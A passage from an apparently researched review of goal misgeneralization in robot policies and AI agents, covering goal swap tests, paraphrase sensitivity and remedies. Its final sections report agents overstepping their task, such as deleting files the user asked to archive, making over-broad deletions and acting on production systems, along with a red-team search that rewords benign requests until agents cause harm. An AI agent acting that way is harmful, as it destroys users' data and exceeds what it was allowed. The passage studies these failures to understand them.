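Better evidence comes from a goal swap test, which changes only the supplied goal and checks whether the behavior changes to match. Jiang and colleagues ran one on the Object scenes. In an instruction such as "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket", they replaced "ketchup" with the name of another item on the table. The new item was visible, within reach and present in the training data. They tested two VLAs and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which learn to predict future video as well as movements.

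They recorded which object the arm made a committed move towards and which it delivered. They also ran the two VLAs on a physical robot, in six scenes with the same six objects in different layouts.

| Policy | Went for the usual object | Went for the requested object | Delivered the usual object | Delivered the requested object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulated | 86.5% | 13.0% | 69.5% | 11.5% |
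| GR00T N1.7, simulated | 96.5% | 1.3% | 90.9% | 0.5% |
| FastWAM, simulated | 98.3% | 0.5% | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| LingBot-VA, simulated | 96.3% | 1.8% | 84.4% | 1.3% |
| π0.5, physical robot | 80.8% | 10.8% | 74.2% | 5.8% |
| GR00T N1.7, physical robot | 94.2% | 4.2% | 90.8% | 3.3% |

With the original instructions, all four policies had succeeded at least 98% of the time in the simulated scenes. Learning to predict video did not help the two world-action models, which did about as badly as GR00T. In the physical tests, all six tables held the same objects, so the policies must have been responding to the layout.

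The policies do respond to language. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with a random sentence, such as one about a lamp lying next to a shoe, GR00T delivered the usual object only 52.8% of the time, far less often than when the instruction named a different grocery. The other three policies showed the same ordering, though the gap for π0.5 was small (64.9% with a random sentence, 69.5% with a different grocery). A sentence in the familiar form seems to trigger the familiar routine, and the noun in it has little effect on which object the arm goes to.

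### A word the network keeps but does not act on

Jiang and colleagues then tested whether the networks internally represented the requested object. They mainly used a linear probe, which predicts a label from a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers. They recorded the internal vectors for every pairing of scene and requested object, fitted the probe to some of the pairings, and tested it on the rest. The probe identified the requested object almost perfectly in both VLAs, before and after fine-tuning. It also identified the scene almost perfectly.

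A probe shows that information is present, but the rest of the network may make little use of it. An invented example with two numbers makes this concrete. Let t be +1 if the instruction asks for the milk and −1 if it asks for the soup, and let c be −1 because soup is the usual object in this scene. Suppose the action network computes

y = c + 0.8t,

and the arm goes to the milk if y is positive and to the soup if y is negative. A request for soup gives −1.8 and a request for milk gives −0.2, so the arm goes to the soup both times. A probe could read t without error, and the instruction changes y a great deal, but the scene still determines the choice.

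Real policies behave somewhat like this. Jiang and colleagues converted the intermediate results in each action network into movements and compared them under different instructions. Naming another object on the table changed the movements more than naming something absent from the scene, and a random sentence changed them most. The analysis used one successful run per policy. It measured only the size of the change, not whether the movement shifted towards the requested object.

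The probe result is less surprising than it sounds, because the probe read the vectors at the positions of the instruction's words, and one of those words was "milk". Its success shows that fine-tuning didn't erase the word, but not that the network ever connected the word to the carton on the table. Attention is the mechanism by which one token draws information from others. In one example from π0.5, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but attention from the words for the target stayed on the tomato sauce. So "encoded" here may mean only that the network still holds the noun, not that it represents where the requested object is.

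Two other measurements are consistent with the behavior. Instruction tokens supplied roughly a quarter of the measured input to π0.5's action network on LIBERO, and about a tenth on the physical robot. A small share need not be a fault, since one noun is enough to specify a target. Jiang and colleagues also split the vectors at the instruction's words into 12 recurring patterns. During fine-tuning, every pattern came to depend more on the scene and less on the requested object, in every layer they analyzed from the second onwards. They state that none of this establishes what causes the failure.

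Chen and colleagues come closer to a causal test. While π0.5 worked on one Object task, they repeatedly took the internal state that its action network reads and replaced it with the state from a different task. The gripper ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none of 200 control runs, and GR00T gave a similar result. So the state steers the arm, but it contained information from the other task's image as well as its instruction, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction. Neither policy ever completed the other task.

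### Earlier tests and a fault in one of them

Jiang and colleagues built on three benchmarks that had already exposed the problem. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) altered LIBERO's objects, positions, instructions, tasks and backgrounds. Policies that scored above 90% on the original tasks fell to around zero under some of these changes. In one demonstration, the researchers replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup and told the robot to pick up the dressing, but it took the soup. When they removed the dressing without replacing it, the gripper closed on the empty space where it had been.

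But some of the published scores are unreliable. Chen and colleagues point out that the released code read each instruction from a file's name, while the altered instruction was inside the file. In the tests that changed the task, policies received the old instruction and lost points for not carrying out the new one. The maintainers have acknowledged the error. With the right instructions, Chen and colleagues measured success of between 9% and 53% for π0.5 and GR00T, depending on the group of tasks. That is still poor, since a simple hand-written program that was given every object's position scored 90% on one of the same tests. The error doesn't affect the salad dressing demonstrations, where the instruction stayed the same. Zhou and colleagues also reported that a meaningless string like "xxx" left the robot's movements nearly unchanged, but the drops that Jiang and colleagues found with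 random sentences suggest this doesn't hold in general.

Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, a set of 50 tasks that pair LIBERO's layouts with new, feasible instructions. It scores separately whether the robot did what the instruction asked and whether it did the old training task instead. On average, π0.5 completed the requested task 13.2% of the time and the old one 60.9% of the time. For OpenVLA-OFT, the averages were 0.4% and 78.6%.

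Removing the old target from the table and repeating the same instructions raised average success at the requested task from 20% to 40% across three policies. For π0.5, it rose from 24% to 54%. So in many of the earlier failures, the robot could have done what it was told, but the presence of the familiar object was enough to divert it.

In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) kept the scenes fixed and changed one part of the instruction at a time. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of attempts at 40 original tasks and 21.4% of attempts at 59 new ones. Among the new tasks, it did best when the change involved opening a drawer (31.7%) or handling a different object (29.3%), and worse when it had to tell two similar objects apart by their location (11%). When the instruction named a new destination, such as the stove instead of the plate, it failed all 260 attempts.

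LangGap counts only successes, so a zero could mean that the robot took the bowl to the old destination or that it dropped the bowl on the way. When Chen and colleagues watched a similar test, the robot neatly completed the old placement in 29 of 30 runs with a new destination. Across 381 runs of π0.5 with various changes to the instruction or the scene, they judged that the robot followed a familiar routine in 69%, followed the change at least approximately in 27%, and moved incoherently in 4%.

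### One kitchen, ten tasks

Policies do follow the instruction in the Goal scene, where the image doesn't reveal which task is wanted. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, replaced the original instruction with one for another of the ten kitchen tasks. Two versions of GR00T N1.7 completed the requested task in 92% and 96% of attempts, and almost never did the original one. The paper cites a similar result of 97% for OpenVLA-OFT. GR00T's architecture therefore doesn't prevent it from following instructions, and it most likely fails on the Object scenes because training there never required it to follow them.

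This success is narrow, because each of the ten instructions had occurred with that kitchen during training. When Hou and Zhao gave π0.5 new instructions in the same kitchen, it succeeded on 30% of them. Chen and colleagues found that it often carries out a different task from training, one that the new wording seems to trigger. Asked to put the plate on the cabinet, for example, it may put the bowl there, as it did in training. This is misreading in a fuller sense than anything in the Object scenes, because the wording does determine what the model does, but leads it to the wrong task.

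Jang and colleagues also tried giving no instruction, expecting a safe robot to hold still. All six policies started moving in every one of 200 attempts. π0.5 completed one of the ten tasks 94% of the time, most often putting the bowl on the plate, while NVIDIA's own version of GR00T most often put the bowl on top of the cabinet. Since the scenes were identical, the preference must come from the trained weights. It acts as a small hidden objective that a real instruction normally overrides, but it can also show up when the robot cannot carry out its instruction. Given sentences such as "eat the cream cheese", the two versions of GR00T completed some kitchen task in 61% and 73% of attempts.

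Adding the words "if no task is given do not move" stopped none of the six policies, and three of them completed more unrequested tasks than before. The instruction is clear to a person, but the policies had never seen a demonstration of holding still. In five of them, the sentence changed which unrequested task they did. It did more harm to the sixth, SmolVLA, whose success rate fell from 75.5% to 1% when the sentence was added before its ordinary instructions.

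### Making the instruction count

The most direct remedy is to add training examples in which different instructions require different actions in the same scene. Collecting these on a robot is slow, so *CAST* (2025) generates them from existing recordings. At points along a recorded path, it generates another instruction that would have made sense there and reduces it to a simple command. A policy trained on such commands then produces the matching movements. *CAST* adds this new ending to the training data with its instruction.

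A few demonstrations of alternative tasks can make a robot much more likely to succeed at them. Fang and colleagues trained a physical robot on 20 demonstrations of the main task in each scene and varied how many it got of the alternatives. Over four alternative tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts with no demonstrations of the alternatives, 8 of 40 with one of each, and 22 of 40 with two.

Hou and Zhao had less success as they added tasks. Training on one new task raised success at it from under 4% to 90%, which may be little more than memorization. Training on five new tasks and one old one raised success on the new ones from zero to 28%, but this fell to 4% when they mixed in all 40 original tasks. Their conclusion that this is a basic limit on what current VLAs can learn seems too strong, since they used a lightweight form of fine-tuning on a single graphics card, and Jang and colleagues'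 kitchen results show a VLA handling ten tasks in one scene.

What the policy learns also depends closely on which examples trainers add. Chen and colleagues' paired training had worked well on a physical arm when objects moved. In the test with new destinations, it cut wrong placements from 29 of 30 to 3 of 30. But when the instruction named a different object to pick up, the retrained policy still took the bowl. The added examples had varied where things were, but every instruction in them had involved a bowl.

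Another approach leaves the trained policy alone and changes how the robot uses its output. Fang and colleagues compute two movements from the same image, one with the instruction (a_with) and one without it (a_without), and exaggerate the difference:

a = a_without + ω(a_with − a_without).

Setting ω to 1 gives the ordinary policy. In the invented milk-and-soup example, the movement is −1 without an instruction and −0.2 with a request for milk, a difference of 0.8. Setting ω to 1.5 gives −1 + 1.5 × 0.8 = +0.2, so the arm goes to the milk.

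On LIBERO-CF this raised π0.5's success at the requested task from 13.2% to 16.8%. Training a separate network on images alone to supply a_without raised success to 21.7% and cut completions of the old task from 60.9% to 36.2%. The method needs no new demonstrations, but when the model had two of each alternative, it still raised successes from 22 to 30 out of 40. Each round of computation takes about 1.6 times as long, and setting ω too high makes the arm clumsy. The method helped OpenVLA-OFT very little, raising success from 0.4% to 2.1%.

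Exaggerating the instruction's effect can only help if that effect already points towards the right object, so even these modest gains are evidence about the gap between encoding a goal and acting on it. For π0.5, the effect evidently does point that way in some cases, which is stronger evidence of a usable goal inside the network than a probe can give. OpenVLA-OFT may have almost no effect to amplify.

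Other researchers change the training method. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) describes *LangForce* and Residual Semantic Steering as ways to make a policy depend less on what the scene suggests. It also describes other methods that help the policy locate the object named in the instruction. But when Fang and colleagues randomly left out the instruction during training, a common preparation for this kind of guidance in image generators, π0.5 became far worse because it learned to act without instructions.

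### A wrong goal or a copied movement

The case for calling this goal misgeneralization looks fairly strong. The robots keep their skill and use it to deliver an object that nobody asked for. They also largely meet Shah and colleagues' further condition, that the system be capable of the intended goal, because π0.5 often does the requested task once that object is gone, or after a couple of demonstrations.

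Someone could object that these policies are narrow imitators with no goals to misgeneralize. Researchers fine-tuned them on a few dozen demonstrations of each task, and on this view they reproduce whichever movement went with the most similar training example. The gripper that closes on empty air looks much more like it is copying a movement than trying to get the salad dressing. The same is true of the grippers in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, which closed at the requested object's old position after somebody had moved it.

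Jiang and colleagues' experiment doesn't distinguish between these readings. They kept the scenes fixed, with the usual object always in its usual place, so an arm that went for the object would look the same as one that went to the place. Chen and colleagues separated the two by swapping the requested object with another and then shifting both a short way. In all nine attempts, π0.5 went to the shifted position of the wrong object, which was now near the requested object's old spot. So it was doing more than replaying fixed coordinates. But the shift was small, and a good imitator also learns to correct its aim by a few centimeters.

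The CoinRun agent, by comparison, pursued its wrong goal through levels it had never seen. The robots have mostly faced familiar scenes, and none of these studies applies Langosco and colleagues' formal test for telling goal-seeking from fixed reactions. For now, "misread goal" is an accurate term for the failures in either case, because the instruction was adequate and the robots didn't follow it. Calling them goal misgeneralization in the full sense requires more evidence that the robots are pursuing a goal.

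Some of that evidence would be easy to collect. Researchers could ask for the milk, move the soup to a spot on the table it never occupied in training, and put an obstacle in the robot's way. If the robot went around the obstacle, picked up the soup, and tried again after someone knocked it out of the gripper, its behavior would be hard to describe as copying. If it reached for the soup's old spot or stopped at the obstacle, that would support the imitator reading.

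In Chen and colleagues' experiments, quadrupling the number of demonstrations did not fix the problem, so having too few demonstrations probably isn't the whole explanation. A harder test of the imitator reading would use a policy trained on a very large and varied collection of robot data in which a few scenes were still paired mostly with one task. If the policy handled new objects and layouts well but kept bringing the soup in the soup scene, lack of skill or experience would no longer be a good explanation.

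## When different wording of one instruction changes the behavior

A policy is sensitive to paraphrase if rewording an instruction changes its behavior even though the goal is the same. "Turn on the stove" and "switch on the cooktop" mean the same thing, so a policy that succeeds with only one of them fails because of the wording. The opposite fault is ignoring the instruction, as when a robot brings soup whatever anyone asks for and however they phrase the request.

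A paraphrase test rewords an instruction without changing the goal and checks that the behavior stays the same. A policy that ignores its instructions passes every time. It would fail a goal swap test, which changes the goal and checks that the behavior changes too. A good score on reworded instructions therefore means little until someone has shown that the policy uses the instruction at all.

### Robustness from ignoring the instruction

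Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, measured both things on the same policies. They ran LIBERO tasks with the training instruction, then with the instruction for another task in the same group, while still scoring the robot on the original task. If the robot succeeds with the wrong instruction, it didn't need the right one. They define

language share = (success with the right instruction − success with the wrong one) / success with the right instruction.

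OpenVLA-OFT needed the instruction for 100% of its success on the Goal tasks, which all take place in one kitchen, but for only 2% on the Object tasks, where the scene alone shows what the task is. Rewording the instruction lowered its success rate by 10.4 percentage points on the Goal tasks and by an amount indistinguishable from zero in the other groups. The original OpenVLA, an older policy, needed the instruction for at least 97% of its success in every group, and rewording lowered its success rate by between 15.6 and 38 points. Testing only rewording, and only on the Object tasks, would therefore make OpenVLA-OFT look much better than OpenVLA at understanding instructions, even though it hardly used the instruction on those tasks.

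This is partly arithmetic, because a rewording that is no worse than a wrong instruction can't reduce success by more than the instruction contributes. But a policy can depend on its instruction and still succeed when the wording changes. On the Goal tasks, every policy scored zero with the wrong instruction, yet rewording removed only 7% of π0.5's success, compared with 48% of the original OpenVLA's.

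Fei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested fine-tuned VLAs with blank instructions in *LIBERO-Plus* and concluded that the models largely ignore language. Zhou and colleagues attributed much of the apparent stability under rewording to overfitting. The language shares show that even a single policy can largely ignore language on some groups of tasks but not on others.

### Changing a single word

In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) searched for pairs of instructions that differ by one edit and produce very different results. π0.5 turned on a stove in LIBERO 100% of the time when the instruction was "switch on the stove" and 2% of the time when it was "switch on the hot plate". They also tested its predecessor, π0, on SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of real tabletop tasks. π0 succeeded 69% of the time when the instruction was "purple eggplant goes on the sponge" and 8% of the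 time when the word "purple" was removed. Even changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised the success rate by 44 points.

Some of these effects followed a pattern. Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered π0's score by 19 points and π0.5's by 56. General words such as "can" and "drink" led to lower scores than specific everyday names, including names that never appeared in the training data. Other effects were irregular. Adding "purple" before "eggplant" raised the score by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another.

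The swings were concentrated in tasks that π0.5 had trained on. Watts and Cui tested 426 pairs of phrases on LIBERO and found a significant swing of at least 18 points in 44% of the pairs from trained tasks, compared with 5% of the pairs from other tasks. They did not correct for the number of comparisons, and about 5% of pairs would pass their threshold by chance, so only the trained tasks show clear evidence of swings. A language model proposed the pairs after seeing how various phrasings had scored, so 44% isn't the rate for ordinary rewordings.

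The researchers also removed eight of the 23 significant sets of phrases for π0.5 by hand because the losing phrase might have fitted more than one object in the scene. They kept sets in which the ambiguous phrase won. That is defensible, since clarity can't explain why an ambiguous phrase won, but it means the count depends partly on the researchers' judgment.

Deliberately convoluted instructions cut π0.5's success on trained tasks from 97% to 47%. On untrained tasks, it succeeded about half the time whether the wording was standard, natural or convoluted. This looks like another case of robustness from inattention, and Watts and Cui suggest that the policy attends to language only where it was trained to. But that can't fully explain the result, because the best phrasing they could find raised success on untrained tasks from 52% to 66%.

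The search for such phrasings ran for three rounds. In each round, a model wrote 16 versions of an instruction, the simulator scored them, and the next round built on the scores. For π0, the standard instructions left a 21-point gap between tasks whose nouns appeared in the training language and tasks with unfamiliar nouns. With the best phrasing for each task, the gap fell to 3 points. The gains held on object layouts that weren't used to choose the phrasings, so they were not just lucky picks. However, the comparison covers only five familiar tasks and seven unfamiliar ones.

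This is some of the best evidence that robots fail at unfamiliar tasks partly because they misread them. The weights were the same under every phrasing, so the robot already had the skill to succeed at many of the attempts it failed with the standard wording. That comes close to meeting Shah and colleagues' capability condition. But a lucky phrase might improve the robot's movement rather than its choice of target, and a success rate doesn't distinguish the two.

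### Synonyms, questions and hints

*LIBERO-Para*, by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), is a larger and more systematic test, with 4,092 rewordings of the ten instructions for the LIBERO kitchen. The seven policies tested lost between 22.8 and 51.9 percentage points on the rewordings.

The benchmark varies the object's name separately from the way the instruction expresses the action. Replacing the object's name, for example "stove" with "range", lowered success the most. Depending on the policy, success was 20 to 51 points lower than with rewordings that kept the name. Li and colleagues kept every object's name in their rewordings, which is probably the main reason OpenVLA-OFT lost about 10 points on theirs but 33 on LIBERO-Para.

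Indirect requests also did badly. Average success fell from 83% with the original wording of the action to about 48% when the instruction became a question or a hint. But these are doubtful paraphrases. "The stove is still off" could be a request or a complaint, and "no" is a reasonable answer to "Is the stove heating up?", so a robot that does nothing in response has not clearly misread its goal.

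Even in more careful sets, it is hard to tell whether a rewording changes the task. One member of Li's team checked 240 of the team's rewordings by hand and judged that 32% changed the task, although a language model had approved them all. The losses were similar on the remaining rewordings, so the changed tasks don't account for the result, and they can't explain the trouble with "range" either.

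Training on more tasks didn't help. A version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on four times as many tasks as another lost 32.4 points, compared with 33.2 for the other. The extra tasks came with their own fixed instructions, so they didn't train the policy to treat two names for one object alike.

In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran LIBERO-Para on six released policies, some of them newer. All six scored 96.5% to 98.1% on standard LIBERO, but 51% to 82% on the reworded instructions. Only three runs met the researchers' strict standard for reproducing a published system, and those scored 51%, 71% and 74%. The best policy Kim and colleagues tested scored 76%, so there is little sign that newer robot policies handle rewording much better.

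### An error that averaging does not remove

If each wording merely added some random error to the robot's movements, averaging over several wordings would remove most of it. Li and colleagues explain why this need not work. Let a* be the right action, and suppose that wording k makes the policy produce a* + b_k + ε_k. Here b_k is a steady error that comes with the wording, and ε_k is a random error that averages zero. The expected squared error of the mean action over K wordings is then

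‖(1/K) Σ b_k‖² + (1/K²) Σ E‖ε_k‖².

The random term shrinks as K grows. The steady term shrinks only if the errors from different wordings point in different directions and cancel.

In practice, the errors caused by different wordings mostly did not cancel. On the Spatial tasks, the original OpenVLA succeeded 85.6% of the time with its training instruction and 47.6% with a single rewording. The researchers then gave it three rewordings at every step and carried out whichever of the three resulting actions was closest to the other two. It succeeded 53.2% of the time, which is not distinguishable from the result with one rewording.

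The policy's confidence also did little to distinguish its training instruction from other wordings. Given that instruction and three rewordings, the policy was most confident in the action from the training instruction 37% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Such a policy would have little basis for asking questions in the way Herd proposes.

### Between the language model and the arm

*Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) places the source of the steady error after the language model, in the part of the network that produces movements. Yin and Zhang mainly study VLA-Adapter, in which a language model that also takes the image as input passes its features to a separate action policy.

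Yin and Zhang ran the same situation twice, once with the standard instruction and once with a rewording. In the reworded run, they replaced the language model's features with those from the standard run just before the last block of the action policy, and changed nothing else. Success rose from 60% to 96%. They conclude that the language model keeps the correct task and the action policy mishandles it.

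The swap alone doesn't establish this, because the new features came from the standard instruction and would have repaired the behavior even if the language model had retained no information about the task from the reworded one. A less prominent experiment is better evidence. From eight of the kitchen tasks, the researchers estimated 32 directions in which rewording shifts the features, then removed those directions from the features for the other two tasks. This added no information about what the robot was supposed to do, yet success rose from 55% to 90%. Removing random directions left the movements about as far from the correct ones as before.

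So the features contained both the goal and a shift that reflected only the wording, and the action policy responded to both. The closed-loop part of this test had only 20 episodes. The test also doesn't place the fault in a single component, because a better encoder would have shifted the features less and a better action policy would have ignored the shift.

Replacing the features in VLA-Adapter's final block removed 96.8% of the difference that rewording made to its movements, but replacing those in the best single layer removed only 10.5% in SmolVLA and 31.3% in π0.5. Those two networks mix the instruction with the image across many layers, and no single layer accounts for most of the difference.

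As a remedy, the researchers added a frozen text encoder that receives the instruction but not the image, and retrained the action part from scratch on the standard instructions. Success on LIBERO-Para rose from 46.8% to 70.9% for VLA-Adapter and from 4.5% to 49.1% for SmolVLA. π0.5, which already performed better, gained only 2 points.

For VLA-Adapter, the gain depended on removing the task from the old route. When the researchers added the new encoder but left the original instruction in place, success barely changed, at 47.3%. The network hardly used the cleaner version of the goal that the new encoder supplied. When the researchers gave the two routes conflicting instructions, success was 5% with the right instruction in the new encoder and 44% with it in the old route.

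### Retraining the policy or rewriting the request

A less demanding remedy is to train on more wordings. Li and colleagues trained the original OpenVLA for about another hour on its existing demonstrations of the ten Spatial tasks, using 210 different phrasings. Rewording the instructions then had no measurable effect on its performance, while a control trained for just as long on the original ten instructions still dropped 32 points when they were reworded. The improvement extended to polite, wordy phrasings that the researchers had kept out of training. The model trained on 210 phrasings still failed almost every time it received the wrong instruction, so it had not learned to ignore the words.

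This result supports the weak form of the objection and counts against the strong form. Training on ten fixed sentences did not determine how the network should respond to any other sentence, and it responded badly. But an hour of training with suitable variation corrected most of the problem, at least for these ten tasks in simulation.

The version of π0 that Watts and Cui tested had already been trained on reworded instructions, but it still showed the 61-point swing with the eggplant. Many of its test tasks involved objects whose names were missing from its training language, which is harder than recognizing a new phrasing of a known task.

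Watts and Cui changed the instructions given to the policy without changing the policy itself. They collected scores for 5,453 combinations of task and phrase, and a language model turned these into 10 to 20 written rules. One rule is to keep "plate" and never write "dish", and another is to write "on" instead of "onto". Before the robot moves, a second model rewrites the user's request once according to the rules.

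On twelve π0 tasks that were not used to develop the rules, rewriting the instructions raised success rates by 16% to 27% in relative terms. The starting rates were around 25%, so the gain was only about 4 to 6.5 percentage points. The test requests included 363 distinct ones from people aged 11 to 85, who had watched a video of each task and asked for it as they would ask an eight-year-old, an adult or a robot. Without rewriting, π0 succeeded on 23% of attempts at these 363 requests.

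Having a model rewrite the requests without the learned rules produced some of the gain. Adding the rules improved results by a further 5% to 29%, though the smallest of those gains was not statistically significant. On LIBERO, rules raised π0.5's success rate on trained tasks from 93.6% to 97.8% but did not change it on untrained ones. Much of that improvement came from replacing a few words. Changing "hot plate" or "burner" to "stove" raised success by 45 points on the phrases that used those terms, which were only about 9 of the 200 tested.

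Rules learned on some tasks help on others, which suggests that part of the misreading is a regular feature of the learned mapping, as we would expect if the objection is right, rather than a separate accident in each task. Such rules have a limit, though, because no fixed rule about the word "purple" could be right for both tasks in the eggplant example.

### What the robot does instead

A failed attempt can mean that the robot left the task unfinished, completed a different task, or ignored the instruction. These outcomes have different implications for the objection, and most of the success rates above combine them.

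To help distinguish poor execution from failure to identify the task, Kim and colleagues compared each failed path of the robot's arm with the average successful path for that task. They counted a failure as poor execution if its path was about as close to the average as successful paths usually are. Depending on the policy, 80% to 96% of failures diverged further than that, and they interpret these as failures to identify the task. Most failures are therefore unlikely to be last-moment fumbles. But the arm would also diverge if it wandered, stopped halfway or competently did a different task, so the figure doesn't show that the robot was pursuing some other goal.

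An unfinished task gives the objection the least support, because a stalled arm isn't pursuing another goal. The wording still disrupted the behavior, which is a defect in how the system turns a goal into action.

The objection is supported most directly when a robot completes the wrong task. Chen and colleagues' robot did this when they asked it to put the plate on the cabinet and it put the bowl there instead, but that request was new in content as well as wording. The evidence for pure rewordings is less direct. Yin and Zhang compared the movements that each rewording produced with those produced by each of the ten standard kitchen instructions in the same situation. The closest match was the right task in 94% of cases for π0.5, 68% for VLA-Adapter and 52% for SmolVLA, where chance would give 10%. In the other cases a different task was the closest match, but some task has to be the closest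 even when the movements are meaningless, so these cases don't show that the robots carried out wrong tasks.

The 2% success rate for "switch on the hot plate" doesn't show whether π0.5 froze, wandered or did something with an actual plate. Researchers could easily check whether it completed a different task by running the simulator's automatic success checks for all ten kitchen tasks on every failed attempt.

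A system that ignores its instruction supports a different part of the objection, the claim that a supplied goal may have no influence on behavior. Yin and Zhang saw this on a physical robot. VLA-Adapter had six tasks with the same four objects, and it made the same motion whatever the instruction. Its success rate was 0% with both the standard wording and the rewording, so it was perfectly consistent by a paraphrase test. A motion that accomplishes nothing is a weaker example than a robot that efficiently delivers the soup, because it may only show that the training failed.

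### Language models and the scoring of their answers

Language models are trained on far more ways of phrasing a request than a robot policy fine-tuned on ten sentences, so one would expect their behavior to change less with wording. This is hard to measure because rewording a question can change the form of a model's answer without changing its content.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from rigid scoring. They gave seven models six sets of questions, with 12 prompt templates for each set. One common method scores multiple-choice answers by the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options. By that method, the accuracy of Gemma-2, an open model, on a science test ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model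 judged whether the written answers were correct, the standard deviation was half a point. Human raters largely agreed with that model's judgments.

This convincingly corrects the average scores, but a stable average can hide changes in individual answers. Of the questions that people checked by hand, 73% received the same verdict under all 12 templates, while the other 27% were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. Such a change can affect someone who gives an agent a single instruction, even if the gains and losses cancel out over a whole test. The evidence is also limited to questions with known answers and models from early 2025 or before.

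*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tests something closer to a choice between goals. In its dilemmas, a model decides whether to attend first to a living being or to an object. The researchers reworded 262 of the prompts and found no statistically reliable change in how often four models put the living being first. But each dilemma offered two explicit options, which leaves much less room for misreading than a long task does.

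The broadest measurement for agents is in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, where Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. The researchers had a language model write five casual versions of each request, with typos and abbreviations. They divided accuracy on these versions by accuracy on the originals and capped the result at 1.

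Most agents coped well when tools timed out or data arrived in a different format, but their sensitivity to reworded instructions varied much more from model to model. Rabanser and colleagues find this counterintuitive, since a rephrased request seems like a milder disturbance than a broken tool. The newest models were generally only modestly steadier.

Some of the remaining sensitivity on GAIA could be an artifact of the kind Hua and colleagues describe, because the benchmark requires the final answer to match a reference exactly, apart from some formatting. τ-bench avoids this by comparing the airline's final database with the correct one. But it gives a zero both to an agent that books the wrong flight and to one that gives up, and only the wrong booking could be a competently pursued misreading. The agents also often got different results from repeated runs of an identical prompt, so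 when a task fails after a rewording, the rewording may not be the cause.

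## Telling a badly specified goal from a misread one

An airline agent that books the wrong flight may have misread a clear request, or it may have followed a request that didn't express what the customer wanted. The bookings look the same either way. To tell these cases apart, we need a standard for what the request meant that doesn't depend on what the agent did.

One workable standard is how a competent, informed reader would understand the stated goal. This reader is good at the kind of work requested and has the information the agent had or could easily have looked up. If the reader would not have understood the goal as the person meant it, the goal was badly specified. If the reader would have, but the agent pursued something else, the agent misread the goal.

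Suppose someone tells an agent to "clean up the project folder". The agent removes old logs and duplicate files, but also deletes a recovery file that held the only copy of a week of unsaved edits. Almost anyone who has worked on a shared project would have known to keep those edits, so the agent misread the goal. Suppose instead that the edits were in a file called "temp_old_2" that nobody had opened for a year, and nothing distinguished it from the junk around it. A careful colleague might have deleted it too, so the goal was misspecified.

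The agent may also understand the goal but carry it out badly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, includes a case where an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's entire home directory. This happened because an unquoted tilde in a command stands for that directory. The agent had the right target but wrote the wrong command, which is a failure of capability.

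In 76 of the reports, the model pursued a different goal from the user's, for example by deleting files the user had asked it to archive or rename. These are some of the clearest misreadings, since a competent reader wouldn't take "archive" to mean "delete". In another 50, the model acted too broadly, for example by searching a whole home directory for a file in one project. These counts don't show how common such errors are, because people mainly report agents that cause damage. People who have just lost their files may also overestimate how clear their instructions were.

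### What an instruction leaves out

The test is harder to apply to what an instruction leaves out. The person who wanted a clean folder didn't mention unsaved edits. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* connects such omissions to the frame problem, the old AI problem of specifying what an action should leave unchanged. Users often leave this out, so an agent can succeed at its task while changing things nobody wanted changed.

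Users can't solve this by listing everything. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* that a complete instruction would have to include every relevant constraint and expectation, which would defeat the purpose of using ordinary language. Interpreting an instruction therefore includes filling its gaps, and an agent that fills them badly has misread the goal.

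Jones and colleagues used language models to reword harmless computer tasks until an agent did something harmful. Each rewording had to sound like a plausible request and still have a realistic safe interpretation, which is close to the competent-reader test. In one case, the agent was asked to set up a login account with limited privileges and enabled password logins for the whole machine. Vague cleanup requests also repeatedly led to overly broad deletions. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the search found a harmful case for up to 72.5% of its starting points in operating-system tasks. This is the success rate of a deliberate search for failures, not the rate at which ordinary requests go wrong. When researchers checked a sample of the harmful cases by hand, they confirmed 79.5%, so these judgments can be difficult even with a full record of what the agent did.

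*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 wordings of the instruction for each of 69 maintenance jobs, such as deleting stale branches from a code repository. When the instruction named the exact target and the agent acted, it changed something it shouldn't have in 9.6% of runs. The rate rose to 75.1% when the instruction used a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one". A competent reader could not have known which object the person meant either, so most of the increase comes from misspecified goals.

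Even when the instruction named the target, the agent went beyond the necessary scope in 31.4% of the runs in which it acted. Some of these are probably misreadings, but the figure also includes runs where the instruction described the action vaguely and runs where an overly broad command may have been a plain mistake. The agents acted almost as often when a mistake would affect a shared or production system (64.0% of runs) as when its effects would be contained (65.5%). This is better evidence of poor reading, because a competent reader would be more careful in the first situation.

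A competent reader who found three objects that all fit "the old one" would not simply pick one, so an agent that does has made its own error, even though the goal was misspecified. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, call this "interpretation-level misalignment". In their example, a user tells an agent to "handle" a request, and the agent pays the user's overdue tickets, although it could have declined the request or asked what to do. They distinguish this from choosing the wrong tool, such as sending Daniel money when the user asked to request $30 from him, and from filling in a wrong value, such as $300 instead of $30.

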